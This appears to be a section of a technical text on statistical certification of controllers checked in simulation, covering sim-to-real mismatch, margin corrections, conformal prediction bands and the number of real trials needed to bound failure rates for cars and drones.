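An engineer can draw starting states exactly as they occur in use and still get the failure rate wrong, because her rollouts come from a simulator. Suppose that the starting states keep their distribution and something else changes, such as the tyres, the wind, the sensors or the controller. A state that succeeded in simulation may then fail on the road. The binomial test still gives a correct bound ε on the failure rate of the simulated system. The mistake comes afterwards, when the engineer takes ε as the failure rate of the real one. (The calculations in this section are made here unless a source is named.)

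### Which step of the proof fails

Errors in the simulator's dynamics are the most damaging difference. Write $J_{\text{real}}(x)$ for the margin that the real system achieves from $x$ under the induced controller, and $V_{\text{real}}(x)$ for the best margin it could achieve. A successful simulated rollout proves that $V(x)>0$, but $V$ is the value function of the simulator's equations, so the rollout proves nothing about $J_{\text{real}}$ or $V_{\text{real}}$. Suppose the Dubins car can steer at only 1.0 radian per second and the simulator uses 1.1. The car starts 0.59 metres from the centre of the disc, pointing straight at it. The simulated car clears the edge by 8 millimetres, but the real car enters the disc by about the same amount, and no steering can keep it out.

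Random disturbances make the outcome from each starting state uncertain, so the violation rate becomes a probability over both the starting state and the gusts. The binomial test still works if the real gusts have the simulated distribution. If they are stronger, a real trip is no longer a draw from the population that the engineer sampled, and her count doesn't apply to it. (The inequality $J\le V$ fails as soon as the value function allows for a worst-case disturbance, whatever the distribution of the gusts.)

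Estimated states cause two problems. First, if the simulator gives the controller the exact state $x$, the rollouts test a different controller from the one in the car, which steers by an estimate $\hat x$ from its sensors. Second, the car uses the same estimate to check whether it is in the candidate safe set $S$. If $\tilde V(\hat x,0)$ is above the threshold and $\tilde V(x,0)$ is below it, the check passes even though the car starts outside $S$. Simulating the sensors and the estimator along with the car solves both problems if the simulated noise is realistic.

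With a delay, the controller steers by where the car was a moment ago. At 0.6 metres per second, the car travels 6 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, so a car pointing straight at the centre needs 0.64 metres to escape instead of 0.58. Rollouts without the delay again test a different controller from the one on the real car.

Coarse time steps make the simulated margin too large, because the simulator can miss the moment when the car is closest to the disc. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car can get at most 3 centimetres closer to the disc between two checks than it was at the nearer check. One can correct for this by counting every rollout with a recorded margin of 3 centimetres or less as a failure.

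The certificate does not hold beyond $T$, even if the simulator is perfect, because the rollouts stopped there. Restarting the clock whenever the car is back in $S$ doesn't solve this, because the new starting states depend on the first part of the trip and don't follow the certification distribution.

Retraining the controller also invalidates part of the certificate, even if the simulator is perfect. The binomial test assumes a fixed controller, and the old rollouts show only what the old controller does. A slight change in the network's weights can reverse the sign of a derivative near a crease, so that the car turns left where it used to turn right. The bound on failures therefore no longer holds, but the bound on truly unsafe states does, because $V$ doesn't depend on the controller and the old steering would still keep the car safe when starting from at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$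 of the old set.

To certify the new controller, the engineer needs rollouts under that controller. She can reuse the old starting states if she didn't use them in retraining and keeps the same $S$. She evaluates the new network along each old trajectory. If it picks the same input at every step, the rollout is unchanged, so she has to simulate only the others again. For a car that always steers at full lock, those could be a small share of the rollouts. If she retrains repeatedly until a test passes, she must also divide β among the attempts, as in the repaired version of Lin and Bansal's loop.

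### Counting near misses as failures

If the engineer knows how large the model error can be, she can allow for it in the count. Let the simulated car under its controller follow $\dot x=F(x)$ and the real one $\dot y=F(y)+w$, where the error $w$ never exceeds $\eta$ in size. Suppose $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that it differs between two states by at most $L$ times their distance. The gap between the two trajectories then grows at a rate of at most $L|y-x|+\eta$. Both start from the same state, so

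$$|y(t)-x(t)|\le\frac{\eta}{L}\big(e^{Lt}-1\big).$$

With $L=1$, $\eta=0.05$ and a horizon of 1, the gap never exceeds $0.05(e-1)$, or about 0.086. The distance to the disc cannot change by more than the car's position does, so $J_{\text{real}}(x)\ge J(x)-0.086$. Every start that fails in reality therefore has a simulated margin of 0.086 or less, and

$$\Pr\big(J_{\text{real}}(x)\le0\big)\le\Pr\big(J(x)\le0.086\big).$$

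The engineer counts every rollout with a margin of 0.086 or less as failed and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound from that count. The result bounds the real failure rate with the same β as before. Since $J_{\text{real}}\le V_{\text{real}}$, it also bounds the share of truly unsafe states.

The allowance grows exponentially with the horizon, from 0.32 at a horizon of 2 to 7.4 at a horizon of 5, so over long horizons almost every rollout would count as failed.

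A more serious difficulty is that induced controllers often switch abruptly, and then $F$ has no Lipschitz constant. Near the crease, two Dubins cars a millimetre apart can turn in opposite directions at the maximum rate, and half a second later their headings differ by 63 degrees. If a small model error puts the real car on the other side of the crease, the simulated rollout does not predict where it goes.

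Smoothing the controller doesn't help much. If the steering swings from full left to full right over a tenth of a radian of heading, the Lipschitz constant is at least 22, and the formula allows a gap of eight million metres after one second.

Even when the controller switches abruptly, the engineer can still bound the share of truly unsafe states, but not how often the induced controller will crash. To do so, she imagines replaying each rollout's recorded steering on the real car, as she did for neighbouring states. With the steering signal fixed, the car's equations have a Lipschitz constant of 0.6, and the same model error gives a gap of at most 0.069 after one second. She therefore counts margins of up to 0.069 as failures.

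### Error bands around learned dynamics

The margin repair needs a bound on the model error, which engineers seldom know. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measure the error of predicted trajectories directly. Their method, ReCORS, needs no equations for the system. They train a network on recorded trajectories to predict the next state from the current state and action, and apply it repeatedly to predict a whole trajectory. They compare predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories and use conformal prediction to put a band around each predicted step. On average, the bands contain an entire new trajectory 90% of the time. A starting state passes if none of its bands touches an unsafe state.

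Ma and colleagues check 2,000 new starting states in this way. If a fraction $q$ of them pass, their theorem gives the probability of a safe trajectory as at least

$$\Big(q-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times2000}}\Big)(1-0.1)(1-0.05).$$

The square root is 0.030, so even if every state passes, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 83%.

The theorem assumes that the bands hold 90% of the time from each starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, and the errors could be concentrated in the states that pass. Subtracting the 10% instead of multiplying by 0.9 allows for this worst case. If all 2,000 states pass, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of all starting states would pass, so at least 87% of trajectories are safe. The published 83% is below this, so it still holds. If fewer than about 72% of the states pass, the published formula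 gives a higher bound than the corrected argument supports.

Counting failures gives a much stronger bound. The 1,000 calibration trajectories come from the system itself, and if none of them failed, the binomial test would limit the failure rate to 0.3% at 95% confidence. Unlike the count, the bands give a result for each starting state. Ma and colleagues use this in training by penalizing the controller when an approximate version of its bands reaches unsafe states.

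ReCORS was tested on seven simulated tasks. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five rival methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, some rival methods had guarantees that lasted about as long, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost where they started.

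The controller changes throughout training, so Ma and colleagues collect new trajectories in every round. In a simulator this only takes computing time. On a real drone, every round would require new flights, many of them with an uncertified controller. The final certificate would require another set of flights with the finished controller. Ma and colleagues also assume that the controller receives the exact state, an assumption they list as the most important open problem.

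### Measuring the error of a state estimate

*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) presents a method for controllers that have only an estimate of the state. The example is a point robot that must pass between round obstacles. It measures its position with some noise and has to infer its velocity.

Jahanshahi and Chen simulate 500 rollouts and record the largest distance between the true and the estimated state in each. They use the 476th smallest of these distances, 0.0742, as the error radius. In a new rollout, the estimate stays within this radius at every sampling time with probability at least 95%, on average over calibration samples. The guarantee for a single calibration sample is slightly weaker. With 95% confidence, the error exceeds the radius in at most 6.7% of new rollouts. Between sampling times, they let the error grow according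 to the same exponential formula as in the margin repair.

They then enlarge the obstacles by the error radius and compute a value function for the estimated state on a grid, treating the effect of estimation errors as a worst-case disturbance. A filter changes the robot's ordinary input only as much as needed to keep this value from falling below zero. Abrupt switching causes no difficulty because the value function already allows for every error within the radius. If the radius and the other assumed limits hold, the true state stays clear of the real obstacles for all five seconds.

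The calibration is circular, because the radius affects the filter, the filter affects the trajectories, and the trajectories can affect the radius. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In their example the radius never changes, because the input affects the true and estimated velocities equally and cancels out of the error. For most systems a new filter would require a new calibration, and they note that a new time step does too.

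The radius also depends on the disturbances used for calibration. Jahanshahi and Chen's value function allows for strong disturbances, but it relies on a radius measured under mild ones. They allow an unpredictable acceleration of up to 0.1 along each axis and draw it at random for the calibration rollouts, so it mostly averages out. Their estimator never corrects its velocity for this acceleration, so a steady wind at the permitted limit would produce a velocity error of 0.5 along each axis after five seconds. The total error would be at least 0.71, almost ten times the calibrated radius.

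Jahanshahi and Chen point out that the method works only when the true states are available during calibration. In a laboratory, motion-tracking cameras can supply them. For a car on a public road, the engineer would need a second set of sensors much more accurate than the first.

### Assuming a limit on the mismatch

An engineer without enough real trajectories can calibrate on simulated ones and assume the real ones are not too different. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh do this in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. They train a network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state and compute a set that contains all its predictions. They then enlarge this set to allow for the network's prediction errors in 10,000 or more further simulations. The enlarged set is a forward reachable set that should contain a new trajectory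 with a stated probability.

The correction for shifted starting states also applies here, with $d$ now an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real trajectories. For example, if a set must contain 80% of real trajectories and $d$ is 0.15, it has to contain 95% of simulated ones.

In the tests, the "real" system was the same simulator with stronger noise. The table shows how often the prediction error stayed below its calibrated limit.

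| Test | Variance of the noise | Assumed $d$ | Promised | With correction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-dimensional quadrotor | 1.8 times | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Twelve-dimensional quadrotor | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 1.9 times | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The correction was necessary in all three tests to keep the prediction errors within their limit at the guaranteed rate. But for the quadrotor, the enlarged sets contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the correction, because the set computation was already conservative.

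Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories to check that the true distances were within the assumed ones. With that many real trajectories and no failures, an engineer could certify a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 at 95% confidence just by counting.

The same correction works while a system is running. In an example from *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, an F-16 must stay at or above 60 feet for 105 time steps. After 100 steps, a network predicts the remaining five, and 2,000 simulated calibration flights provide an estimate of how much such predictions tend to overstate the margin above 60 feet. The calibration and test flights are all copies of a single trajectory with independent noise added at each step. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. With $d=0.142$,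 the corrected lower limit on the margin held in the required 80% of test flights, while the uncorrected limit held in fewer.

The value 0.142 limits the distance between the distributions of prediction errors. The distance between the flights themselves is only 0.07 at a single time step, but the small differences accumulate to about 0.74 over all 106 recorded altitudes. If the engineer limited the distance between whole trajectories instead, the method would give no result at a permitted error rate of 20%. Measuring the distance between the error distributions takes real flights.

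Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to swarms of drones, with requirements on the drones' relative positions. Their shifted system is a swarm with a reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6. They estimate $d$ by fitting smooth curves to the prediction errors of both systems and measuring how much the curves differ. They acknowledge that the true distance is often unknown beforehand, and treat $d$ as a setting for how cautious the method is.

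A fitted curve gives no confidence level for $d$. The engineer could instead compare the share of prediction errors below each possible limit, because the guarantee depends only on these shares. The earlier runtime-verification study sampled 800 trajectories from each version of a simulated robot arm. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, that is enough to estimate every share to within 4.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is accurate enough for an 80% guarantee, but far too coarse for a failure rate of one in 10,000.

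### What only real trials can show

No simulated data can replace these measurements. Suppose one drone behaves exactly like the simulator, and a second does too, except that from 1% of the states in $S$ its motor overheats and it crashes. The simulated rollouts are the same for both drones, so any rule that uses only those rollouts will certify both or neither. If it reliably certifies the good drone at $10^{-4}$, it also certifies the faulty one. More rollouts would only increase the confidence in both certificates. The low batteries and failed cameras that caused the crashes in Li, Lee and colleagues' drone races are faults of this kind.

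Real trials can put a number on the mismatch. Suppose the engineer draws $n$ starting states from the certification distribution and runs each one both in the simulator and on the real system. Let $g$ be the largest amount by which a real margin falls short of the simulated one. With probability at least $1-\beta$, a new start has a larger shortfall than $g$ with probability at most $\ln(1/\beta)/n$. A real failure requires either such a shortfall or a simulated margin of at most $g$, so

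$$\Pr\big(J_{\text{real}}(x)\le0\big)\le\Pr\big(J(x)\le g\big)+\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

The engineer can bound the first term on the right with as many simulated rollouts as she likes, at a small additional risk. The second term depends only on the number of real trials. With 300 flights and β = 0.05, it is 1%, the same failure rate that 300 crash-free flights would certify without a simulator.

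To certify a lower failure rate without more flights, she needs physical knowledge that also covers untested states, such as a limit on wind speed or motor force. The margin repair can turn such a limit into a bound on the failure rate if the controller doesn't switch abruptly. Otherwise, certifying a failure rate of at most $10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence takes 29,956 real flights without a failure, and another 29,956 after the controller is retrained.
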